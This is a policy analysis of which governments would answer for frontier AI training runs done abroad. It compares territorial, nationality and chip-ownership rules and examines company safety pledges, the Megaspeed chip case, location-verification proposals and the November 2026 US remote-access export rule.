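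U.S. federal policy now focuses on what models can do. Under an executive order of June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency decides which systems are "covered frontier models" based on classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). A model could qualify whether it was trained in Abu Dhabi or Texas. But the framework for developers of these models is voluntary, and the administration reportedly finalized it in early August without making it public, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank.

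Several bills on frontier AI were pending in Congress in early December 2026. Their drafters need to be explicit about training abroad, because US courts presume that federal statutes apply only inside the country unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. A bill that regulated the release of models in the United States would reach foreign-trained models anyway, but one that required companies to report training runs might miss runs in the Gulf unless it explicitly covered them.

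California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The definition does not depend on where the chips are or where the company is based. On the earlier assumptions, a run of that size would take about 11 days on the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, and OpenAI could hardly argue that the location exempted it. The hypothetical run in Malaysia, at a fifth of the threshold, would be too small to count even if a Californian company had ordered it.

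SB 53 requires developers to publish information about a new frontier model when they deploy it and to report critical safety incidents to the state, but it does not require them to report training runs. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. California could therefore receive a summary about a model trained in Abu Dhabi without learning where or when the training run took place.

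New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties. The text the legislature passed in June 2025 covered only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York". Under that wording, the act would cover a model trained in Riyadh once its developer offered it to New Yorkers, but not if the developer used it only internally, outside New York.

The California and New York laws are state laws, and states do not make commitments for the country. If the federal government promised other governments that it would report large training runs, it would need either its own power to collect the information or an arrangement to get it from those two states.

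### Promises that companies have made

Several developers have made promises that cover their own training wherever it takes place. The most international set is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the UK and South Korean governments announced at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024. The sixteen original signatories include G42, the UAE's Technology Innovation Institute and the Chinese developer Zhipu (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Nvidia, the US startup Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025). Moonshot, Alibaba, ByteDance and Humain are not among the twenty signatories.

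The signatories promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before release and, "as appropriate, before and during training". They also promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Taken literally, the last promise would oblige G42 to stop a dangerous training run in Abu Dhabi, Texas or anywhere else.

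The Seoul text also sets a test of nationality by defining a company's "home government" as that of the country where it has its headquarters. Companies are to share information with their home governments as appropriate, and their risk thresholds should align with the international agreements those governments have joined. If the UAE joined an agreement that limited training, G42 would therefore already have promised to take it into account. That promise would still apply after a sale to an American buyer, as long as the headquarters stayed in Abu Dhabi.

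Signatories have kept these promises unevenly. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation group METR, counted twelve companies with published safety policies in December 2025, including G42 but not the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu, MiniMax or 01.ai. The deadline for the original signatories had passed ten months earlier.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has a narrower membership and more detail about controls. President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026 (the administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general). According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train frontier models should have four layers of control:

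- Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the other three and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies agreed in December to hire the outside auditors by the end of the month and set January dates for control standards and board reviews. Two of the six, OpenAI and xAI, are partners in Gulf sites. Nothing in Mascellino's account limits the controls to training inside the United States, so a diligent auditor would also want to see the records of a training run in Abu Dhabi. However, the auditor would report to the company, and the accord creates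 no new regulatory requirements.

### Why a company's pledge is not its state's

International law does not normally treat a private company's conduct as that of its state, unless the company exercises governmental powers or acts on the state's instructions or under its control. Zhipu's signature in Seoul therefore did not bind China, and other governments would have no claim against Beijing if Zhipu never published a safety framework. The Technology Innovation Institute is a closer case because it belongs to the Abu Dhabi government, but it signed as a developer, and its promise covered its own models rather than those of every developer in the UAE.

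Trump's signature on the White House Accord probably does not commit the United States. A state can bind itself by a public declaration, as the International Court of Justice held in 1974 about France's statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but the declaration has to show an intention to be bound. The accord contains promises by companies, and no other state is a party. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described it as formalized self-regulation with only a vague reference to later laws.

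A government could turn company pledges into its own commitment by making them compulsory and answering to other states for the result. Until then, a company or whoever buys it can drop a pledge without anyone having to notify another government.

### Gaps in a nationality pledge

The home state needs the host's permission to inspect a foreign data center, so it would rely mainly on the developer's own records, and a large run leaves many. On the earlier assumptions, 10²⁵ operations take about 7 million hours of H100 time, which would cost $14 million to rent at $2 an hour. That expense ought to appear in the company's accounts. The developer will also have contracts, code and logs that it can read from its own offices.

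Such records are only as reliable as the company that keeps them, and a subsidiary may hold them abroad. Money that never enters the home state is also easier to hide. Caixin Global put Moonshot's offshore investment at $2.2 billion, and a company with that much money outside China could pay a Malaysian landlord without sending anything through a Chinese bank. The home state could compare the developer's records with the host's electricity and chip figures, but it would need an agreement with the host to get those figures. Bank supervisors have long had such agreements, which let a home regulator inspect a bank's foreign branches with the host's consent.

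Some runs have no obvious developer. Suppose Humain and an American company each owned half of a joint venture that trained a model in Riyadh. If the pledge covered subsidiaries *at least* 50 percent owned by a parent company, both Saudi Arabia and the United States would report the run. If it required *more than* 50 percent, neither would. The joint venture's headquarters could serve as a tiebreaker, but the partners could then put it in a state without a pledge.

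Contract training raises a similar problem. If a Gulf ministry paid an American laboratory to train a model, the laboratory's engineers would run the job, and the ministry would own the model and keep its parameters. Both the laboratory and the ministry would fit a definition like California's, which covers whoever trained the model or started its training. The laboratory is the better party to hold to a reporting pledge, because it knows the number of operations and can stop the run. The ministry matters more for a pledge about testing before release, because it decides what happens to the model after training.

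Open-weight models make it even harder to decide which state should report what. A Saudi company could download Moonshot's Kimi K3 and fine-tune it with a small amount of computing power. If Saudi Arabia reported all the computation that went into the new model, most of it would be Moonshot's. Each state should probably report only the operations that its own companies performed.

The home state may also welcome the offshore work. If the Chinese government wants its developers to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic, it benefits when they find advanced chips abroad. Reporting a training run in Johor would also show US officials which data center to investigate, while they are trying to stop such rentals. China would be unlikely to file these reports unless they were confidential or other states agreed not to use them to enforce export controls. US officials have less to hide in the Gulf, where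 they helped to arrange the campuses, but they have shown little interest in binding rules for American developers, at home or abroad.

### The home state's leverage

Supporters of the nationality rule can answer that a company's home state has more influence than any other state over the people in charge. Executives, senior engineers and most of the money are usually there, and they remain after the lease on the foreign chips ends.

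Moonshot's restructuring is good evidence for this. Chinese regulators got the company, which is worth tens of billions of dollars, to give up its Cayman structure by making that a condition of listing in Hong Kong. Caixin Global expected the change to take 6 to 12 months. The regulators could presumably require Moonshot to disclose its offshore training in the same way. Malaysia could cut off the electricity to a Moonshot cluster in Johor, but it has no comparable leverage over the company's plans for the following year.

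The United States has shown similar power over finished models. The Center for American Progress reported that in June 2026 the Trump administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and forced their removal from public access, a step the center called unprecedented. That power came from jurisdiction over Anthropic and its products, so it should apply equally to a model that an American company trained in Abu Dhabi. A nationality rule is therefore better suited than a territorial one to duties that continue after training, such as testing a model, reporting incidents or delaying a release.

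A home state has less leverage over a developer that needs little from it. A company that raises its money abroad, sells to foreign customers and does not want a domestic listing has less to lose by ignoring an instruction, and it can move its headquarters, as Butterfly Effect, the developer of Manus, did. Moving the staff may be harder, and governments can object. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus complied with Chinese rules on exports and foreign investment, although the company had already moved to Singapore.

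Publishing a model's weights also ends much of the home state's control over it. Beijing can still penalize Moonshot for Kimi K3, but it cannot recall the copies people around the world have downloaded. A home state would therefore have to learn about an open-weight developer's training run and test the model before release, so it needs the report from abroad while training is still under way.

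## Which state would answer if responsibility followed the owner of the chips?

Under a chip-ownership rule, Japan would have to report the hypothetical run in Malaysia, because a Japanese company owns the servers. A government could prepare for this rule before anyone trained a model by listing who holds large stocks of chips. But the owner often knows less about a training run than anyone else involved, and can be hard to identify.

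### Owner, financier, operator and user

Four parties can have some control over the same chips. The owner has legal title and can sell or lease them. The financier provides the money and can usually seize the chips if the payments stop. The operator keeps the machines running and can cut off a customer. The user decides what the chips compute.

| Cluster | Owner | Financier | Operator | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
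| Hypothetical run, Malaysia | Japanese leasing company | The same company | Singaporean neocloud | Chinese developer |
| Stargate UAE | Probably G42 | Unclear | OpenAI and Oracle | OpenAI |
| ByteDance's planned cluster, Malaysia | Aolani | Unclear | Aolani | ByteDance |
| Humain's planned expansion, Saudi Arabia | Humain | Partly a Saudi state fund | Humain | Humain's cloud customers |

A pledge that made the owner's state responsible would need to define "owner." Suppose a bank buys servers for a cloud company, which pays in installments and can keep them at the end for a nominal sum. Under the hire-purchase law that Malaysia and Singapore inherited from England, the bank normally keeps title until the last payment. US commercial law would treat the same deal as a loan secured on the servers, with the cloud company as owner. Without a definition, responsibility could therefore fall to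 the bank's state or the cloud company's, depending on which law governed the contract.

### What Epoch AI's data show

Epoch AI publishes separate estimates of who owns AI chips and who uses them. According to its *AI Chip Owners*, most frontier developers do not own the chips on which they train and run their models. The data on users, described in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), cover the computing power available to five leading developers, including OpenAI.

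Epoch AI estimates that five US companies (Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle) control about two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, up from about 60 percent at the start of 2024. The total US share must be higher because other American companies, such as xAI, also own chips. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* puts Google's share of all the computing power sold since 2022 at around 25 percent.

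The data are much less detailed for the other regions. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) has categories for large US cloud companies, xAI and Chinese customers but none for the Gulf or Southeast Asia, so owners there are counted in the remainder. China, the Gulf, Southeast Asia, Europe and everyone else must together hold less than a third. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives the worldwide total Epoch AI had counted by January 2026. The 35,000 GB300s in G42's 2025 approval amount to about 0.6 percent of those 15 million H100 equivalents.

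These estimates reflect control of the chips more than legal title. Epoch AI doesn't apply strict legal or financial criteria when it attributes chips, so an "owner" in its data may be leasing them from someone else.

If the United States made no pledge, an ownership rule would leave at least two-thirds of the world's AI computing power uncovered, wherever the chips stood. If it did make a pledge, it would be responsible for foreign developers who rent from American companies. The UAE's Falcon 180B, which was trained on Amazon's chips, would have counted as an American training run.

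### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that the United States blacklisted in November 2026, is a good test of the rule because its ownership is under investigation.

Megaspeed registered in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023, according to business filings summarized in AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). It is wholly owned by Swiftdata, a Singapore company formed in October 2023, and two Singapore citizens are the only listed officers of both companies. The New York Times traced the business to 7Road, a Chinese gaming company with state-backed investors, from which it split in 2023, according to the summary in World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*. *The Megaspeed Mystery* (Cheong and Lim, 2025) traced the Singaporean behind Megaspeed to another firm he owned, whose address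 was a co-working space where the receptionist had no record of the firm.

Megaspeed won Nvidia's approval within four days of its creation as a cloud business and became the chipmaker's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). The Times put its early purchases at $2 billion, mostly through the US subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese server maker under US sanctions. The filings show assets rising from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, but only $844,555 of cash spent on investment that year. Thairath Online, reporting on a Bloomberg investigation, wrote that Megaspeed had not explained where the money for the chips came from.

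The gap may have an ordinary explanation. Supplier credit and long leases both let a company acquire equipment without a large upfront payment, and accounting standards require it to record most leased equipment among its own assets. Either way, someone else would have financed the chips, and under a lease that party would probably hold title. The balance sheet therefore does not show whether Megaspeed owned the machines it ran.

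Megaspeed's main data centers are in Malaysia, where it works through a unit called Speedmatrix. Speedmatrix leased 18 megawatts from DayOne, a Singapore-based data center operator that is now ending the contract, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026), which repeated a Bloomberg report. At the 1.4 kilowatts per chip assumed earlier, 18 megawatts could run about 13,000 H100s, which could perform 10²⁵ operations in a little over three weeks. Speedmatrix also reportedly ran chips for Alibaba in YTL's Johor building.

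Even Speedmatrix's nationality is in doubt. Malaysiakini describes it as registered in Singapore, but the US blacklist lists it in Malaysia, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), and the "Sdn Bhd" in its name is the Malaysian form for a private company. An ownership rule would make Malaysia responsible for the DayOne cluster if Speedmatrix owned the chips and Singapore if Megaspeed did. If a lender held title, another state could be responsible.

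China is another possibility. US officials have been looking into whether Megaspeed moved chips to China without licenses, and whether it is Chinese in practice despite its Singapore registration, according to Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025), another summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The suspicion rests partly on Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed had imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia saw when it checked the data centers, as summarized in Ben's Bites' *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory*. In late November 2026 Bloomberg added that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang. That link does not by itself show that the chips came from Megaspeed.

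The US government has not said that a diversion took place. It blacklisted Megaspeed citing a "significant risk" of one, and Bot Mutiny found no report of criminal charges against the company. *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company says its business is lawful and that no verifiable evidence supports the allegations, and that it has hired outside lawyers to look into the media reports. Apex Enterprise Solutions, one of the other six blacklisted firms, is reportedly an Alibaba subsidiary. Alibaba says that Apex never diverted restricted chips.

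Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December that Nvidia had cut Megaspeed off in June 2025. He said it did so after meeting resistance when it tried to examine some units, according to *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (The News International, 2026). Investigators had asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records the month before the cutoff, according to a joint statement with the Commerce Department published by the Department of Justice (2026), so their request may have played a part. Huang could not immediately confirm whether Nvidia had told the Commerce Department about its concerns.

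Under an ownership rule, Singapore would most likely be the responsible state. Its authorities have been conducting an inquiry since February 2025, which concerns possible false declarations in the purchase of servers, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). The ministry also repeated that Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. Singapore could complete the inquiry without learning what the servers were used to compute.

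### Registries, lease reports and location checks

To apply an ownership rule, each state would need a register of its nationals' large chip holdings. The threshold for registering could be based on the size of training run the pledge covers. On the earlier assumptions, about 3,200 H100s can perform 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, so a state could ask every company that owned at least that many, or the equivalent, to register. Each entry would need to list the type, number and location of the chips, the owner's parent company and any lender with a claim on the chips.

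A register of purchases would soon go out of date, so owners would also have to report sales and large leases, including the lessee's name. The lease reports matter more for a training pledge because they are the only part of the system that would help identify who is using the chips.

The third part would be a check that the chips are where the register lists them. One method is for a trusted server to send a chip a challenge that only that chip can answer, and time the reply. At the speed of signals in optical fiber, a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds can be at most about 500 kilometers away. A chip in Johor could easily reply in that time, but one in Shanghai, some 3,800 kilometers away, would need at least 38 milliseconds. An owner could make a chip look farther away by slowing the reply, but could make it look nearer only by extracting the secret key that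 identifies it. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a Heritage Foundation commentary that supports making delay-based checks standard, reports that researchers have demonstrated them on H100s.

The main attempt to require such checks is the Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025. Its drafts have become more cautious. The original *Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) gave the commerce secretary 180 days to require location verification on covered chips. The July 2025 *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (House Rules Committee, 2025) let on-site audits, or regular certifications by a US company in control of the chips, replace delay checks. An August 2025 amendment (House Rules Committee, 2025) allowed a year and also covered transfers within a foreign country, such as a sale from one Malaysian company to another.

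The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in early 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*. That version would also require chipmakers to report possible diversion. It is unclear whether Nvidia gave such a warning about Megaspeed. Huizenga (2026), the bill's House sponsor, submitted a milder text in June as an amendment to a larger bill. It starts with a government assessment of possible security mechanisms and incentives for companies to adopt them. The act does not appear to have become law.

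Chipmakers have resisted location verification, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reported. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that a location feature would give attackers a new way into the systems that depend on the chips. This objection has some force against a remote feature built into every chip, but much less against audits. Nvidia announced its own monitoring software in December 2025, but it is optional, so an owner with something to hide would not install it.

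Location checks would be more useful under a territorial rule than under an ownership rule, because a chip can change owners without moving. Only the sale and lease reports could show the change of owner, and they depend on the owner's honesty.

### Gaps in an ownership pledge

Ownership of the chips can change without any change to the training. The Japanese leasing company could sell its servers to a shell company in the Cayman Islands and lease them back, perhaps because a lender asked for it. The same engineers would go on training the same model in the same hall, but the run would no longer count toward Japan's pledge. Attributing the chips to the shell's ultimate parent would solve this where ownership records are good. In Megaspeed's case, reporters and US investigators have spent more than a year trying to establish who the ultimate parent is.

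Leases create the opposite problem, because the chips' use can change without any change to the register. For example, a developer could rent 10,000 chips for 60 days, finish its run and leave. Aviation has the same problem, since the Chicago Convention gives an aircraft the nationality of the state that registers it, even if an airline elsewhere leases it. An amendment in force since 1997, Article 83 *bis*, partly solves this by letting that state transfer safety duties by agreement to the state where the airline is based. Governments could make similar agreements for leased chips, but someone would first have to tell them about the lease.

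An owner could also fail to report a run because it didn't know about it. A leasing company receives rent and perhaps a yearly inventory, and has no access to the customer's files. It could require the cloud provider, as a term of the lease, to declare its largest customers. But if the provider had rented to a reseller, which had rented to a subsidiary, the owner would be relying on promises from companies it had never dealt with.

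In the Gulf, the owner may in effect be the host state, through Humain or G42. Where they own the chips, an ownership rule would make the same state responsible as a territorial rule would, so it would not add a second government to check the first. That state would also be responsible for its tenants. If G42 owns the chips at Stargate UAE, the UAE would have to report OpenAI's training there and question OpenAI while also being its landlord. By contrast, the United States would be responsible for any chips Amazon owned in its planned "AI Zone" in Riyadh.

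### Few, countable and recorded at sale

One argument for an ownership rule is that advanced chips are unusually easy to count. A handful of companies design them, each large order is worth many millions of dollars, and the seller keeps a record. Epoch AI estimated its worldwide total by combining financial reports with analysts' estimates for five suppliers. A government with access to the sales records could count much more accurately. Ownership is also concentrated, so registering five American companies would cover most of the world's AI computing power.

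This is a good argument for counting chips but a weaker one for assigning training runs by owner, since the disputed offshore cases mostly involve smaller, less visible holders. Some computing power also never passes through an ordinary sale. About three-quarters of Google's comes from chips it designs itself, and those chips account for nearly a fifth of the world total.

Sale records can also be false. Singapore's server fraud case, which is separate from Megaspeed's, began with charges against three men and has grown to four people and four companies, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026). When the case became public in 2025, Home Affairs Minister K Shanmugam said the servers had gone to Malaysia but Singapore did not know for certain whether they had stayed there, according to Fortune's *Singapore probes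 potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* noted that individual chips are also much harder to trace once they are inside complete servers.

Still, counting chips made US officials suspicious of Megaspeed, whose imports did not match the capacity of its known data centers. They could make that comparison only because the imports were on record, and a public register would let other governments make it too. Those governments would learn that some chips were missing, but not what the remaining chips in Malaysia had trained.

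## How does the US remote-access rule of November 2026 work, and what does it miss?

Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required a license when a data center abroad uses advanced US-origin chips to supply Chinese companies with more than a small cluster's worth of computing power, whoever owns the chips. The rule comes closer to regulating offshore training than anything in Chinese or host-state law, but it is an export control and does not commit any state to report or limit training.

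### Why renting was not an export

US export controls were designed for goods, software and technical information that cross a border. In January 2009 BIS advised that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to its rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS also considered that letting foreigners use software on a US server was not an export as long as they could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

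This advice mattered much more after October 2022, when the United States began restricting sales of its best AI chips to China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* called cloud access "a path of least resistance" for companies trying to get around limits on physical exports.

In its last week in office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide. It divided countries into 18 close allies with few limits, arms-embargoed countries that could expect refusals, and a large middle group with caps, which included Malaysia, Singapore, the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Orders totaling up to 26.9 million TPP a year for each recipient were exempt, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence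 “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. That is about 1,700 H100s.

The Diffusion Rule would also have controlled the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including some that companies trained abroad on US-origin chips. But on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The November 2026 rule formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule, including its export category for model parameters.

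Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Remote Access Security Act in 2025. It would expand BIS's authority to cover foreigners' remote access to controlled items through the internet or cloud services, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). The House passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. Two Republican and two Democratic senators back the Senate version, S. 3519, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The Senate had not passed the bill when the administration issued its own rule on 16 November, according to the Associated Press story in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). If the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

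### What triggers the license

AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the chip research firm of that name, describes the new rule as treating remote access as an export. The legal mechanism is a little different. The rule itself, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), controls the chips according to who will use them. A company needs a license when all of the following are true:

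- It is exporting advanced AI chips (or servers containing them), moving them from one foreign country to another, or transferring them within a foreign country.
- It has "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data center that serves companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or companies whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there.
- The computing power for those customers exceeds 12 million TPP.

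The rule depends on where the customer is headquartered, and the data center can be anywhere abroad. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, instead described the restrictions as applying to data centers in embargoed countries. The embargo list has more than 20 countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea, and Hong Kong counts as part of China.

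For chips that are already abroad, the important words are "transferring them within a foreign country". US export law treats a change in an item's use as a transfer, even if the item doesn't move. Suppose a data center in Johor bought 5,000 H100s in 2025 to serve Malaysian banks and now wants to rent them to a Chinese developer. The owner, the operator or whoever else makes the change would need a license. Morrison Foerster noted that this applies even to someone who had no part in the original sale.

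Wiley reads the rule as considerably narrowing BIS's earlier advice without entirely overturning it. A customer that rents computing power still does not import anything, but above the threshold, the data center needs a license to supply that computing power with US-origin chips.

Data centers that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". This wording suggests that BIS is relying on the data centers' need for more chips, since it has no easy way to switch off the ones they have.

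The license requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. BIS exempted them because it believes they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption could matter a great deal to ByteDance, which runs one of the world's largest recommender systems at TikTok and also develops language models.

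Under a second requirement, exporters need a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. The commerce secretary can add more countries. Recipients are exempt if they or their ultimate parents are headquartered in the United States, but the supplier has to report the shipments. The reports are monthly, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

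BIS will review applications to serve Chinese customers case by case. Its policy on direct sales to China is stricter for the best chips. In January 2026, BIS (2026) moved exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, under certain conditions, for chips that score below 21,000 TPP and meet a limit on memory bandwidth, such as the H200. A Blackwell chip scores about 40,000 TPP, so it does not qualify. Under the written policies, a Chinese company therefore has a better chance of getting permission to rent Blackwells in Johor than to buy them for Shanghai. However, case-by-case review would let BIS approve nearly every application or almost none.

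### What 12 million TPP can train

BIS adopted TPP in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). A chip's TPP is the number of multiply-and-add steps it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by two, because each step contains two operations, and then by the bit length of the operation. An H100 performs about 495 trillion such steps per second at 16-bit precision, so its TPP is 495 × 2 × 16, or about 15,800.

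The threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 760 H100s, which would draw roughly one megawatt with their servers and cooling. Dividing 12 million by 16 bits gives 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷. At 40 percent of peak speed, the chips would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days and need nearly 13 months to reach 10²⁵, the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

The table applies the same method to clusters discussed earlier, counting a Blackwell chip as 2.5 H100s.

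| Cluster | Total TPP | Multiple of the threshold | Time to perform 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 760 H100s | 12 million | 1 | 13 months |
| Unnamed developer, Malaysia (2,400 chips, if H100s) | 38 million | 3 | 4 months |
| INF Tech, Indonesia (2,300 Blackwells) | 91 million | 8 | 7 weeks |
| Hypothetical run, Malaysia (10,000 H100s) | 158 million | 13 | 4 weeks |
| ByteDance's planned cluster, Malaysia (36,000 Blackwells) | 1.4 billion | 120 | 3 days |

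Every reported cluster of known size is well above the threshold, and so is any cluster that could finish a 10²⁵ run in a reasonable time. A cluster just below the threshold could still repeat the training run for the UAE's Falcon 180B in just under five months, though that model is far behind the current frontier.

The license threshold is based on computing capacity, whereas most proposals for reporting training runs are based on the number of operations, so a rental that needs a license can perform fewer operations than one that doesn't. A Chinese developer that rented 7,600 H100s for a week would be at ten times the license threshold but would perform only about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. If it rented 700 H100s for two years, it could perform almost 2 × 10²⁵ without anyone needing a license. Few developers would do that, because the model would be out of date before they finished it.

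A capacity threshold avoids disputes over whether a cluster is for training or inference. BIS described its concern as the "training or running" of advanced models, and apart from the exemption for recommender systems, a customer's plans for the chips do not affect whether the provider needs a license.

It is less clear whose computing power counts toward the total. BIS's explanation refers to computing power for "an entity" headquartered in a covered country, while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies" and advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves covered customers. If a data center rents 500 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese startups, it exceeds the threshold under Morrison Foerster's wording but not under BIS's. It is safer for an operator to assume that the two startups' computing power is counted together.

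### Origin, place and nationality in one rule

The United States combined elements of the territorial, nationality and ownership rules and added chip origin.

| Element | What it tests | Closest of the three rules |
|---|---|---|
| The chips fall under US export law | Chip origin | None |
| The customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China or another covered country | Nationality of the user | Company nationality |
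| The chips are going to one of five named countries | Place | Territorial |
| The recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States (exemption) | Nationality of the recipient, often the owner | Chip ownership |

The rule depends first on chip origin, because its other tests apply only to chips that the United States claims the right to control. These include US-origin chips wherever they are. Morrison Foerster noted that companies cannot rely on the usual exception for foreign products with a small share of US content, so a server assembled in Taiwan around controlled chips is also covered. Under the foreign direct product rule, which the November rule leaves in place for advanced chips, the United States also claims control over many chips made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. The place of manufacture therefore matters little, even for Nvidia's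 most advanced chips, which depend on factories in Taiwan.

Other governments have disputed this kind of claim. In 1982 the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment based on US technology for a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community objected that goods and technology have no nationality, and that their origin gives a state no jurisdiction over people who hold them abroad. The United States lifted the controls within months. The European objection still carries some weight in international law, but a data center operator that wants next year's Nvidia chips has a strong reason to comply even if its government rejects the US claim.

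The hypothetical run in Malaysia would now need two kinds of license. The Japanese leasing company is not American, so its supplier would need one to ship the chips to Malaysia. Because the developer's ultimate parent is in China, renting to its Singaporean subsidiary would need one as well. Changing the parties changes the answer:

- If an American cloud company received and owned the chips, the supplier would not need a license for Malaysia, but the cloud company would still need one to serve the Chinese developer.
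- If the Japanese company kept the chips in Japan, only the license for the Chinese customer would apply.
- If OpenAI rented the Malaysian cluster instead, only the license for shipping the chips to Malaysia would apply.

Neither new requirement covers OpenAI's use of Stargate UAE, because the UAE is not one of the five countries and OpenAI is American. The rule would cover a Chinese developer that wanted to rent 1,000 H100s from Humain, because the customer test also applies to data centers in Saudi Arabia.

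### Ways around the rule

The rule does not cover chips made without US technology. This gap is small for now, because the foreign direct product rule is so broad and most leading AI chips come from US companies. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate US export controls, because Huawei had probably used US technology to produce them. The November rule also makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have advanced chips made in foreign factories. But if a Chinese company shipped Chinese-made chips to Johor and trained a model on them, BIS would have few practical ways to stop it. Meituan's claim to have trained LongCat 2.0 on Chinese chips suggests this option is becoming more realistic.

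A developer could also rent below the threshold at several sites. Five data centers with 700 H100s each would provide 55 million TPP, almost five times the threshold, but if they were separate, none would need a license. BIS anticipated this by adding up the capacity of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A developer that connected the five sites to train a single model would probably be linking them, but it could use them separately for experiments, fine-tuning and inference. Unrelated providers might also not know about one another, and if the customer linked the sites itself, each provider would see only its own 700 chips.

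According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese laboratories may shift from training abroad and running models at home to training in China and running inference overseas. This would make it easier to stay below the threshold, since a company can spread inference over many small sites far more easily than a large training run. It would also require enough good chips in China. SemiAnalysis says, based on its data, that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have reached the country.

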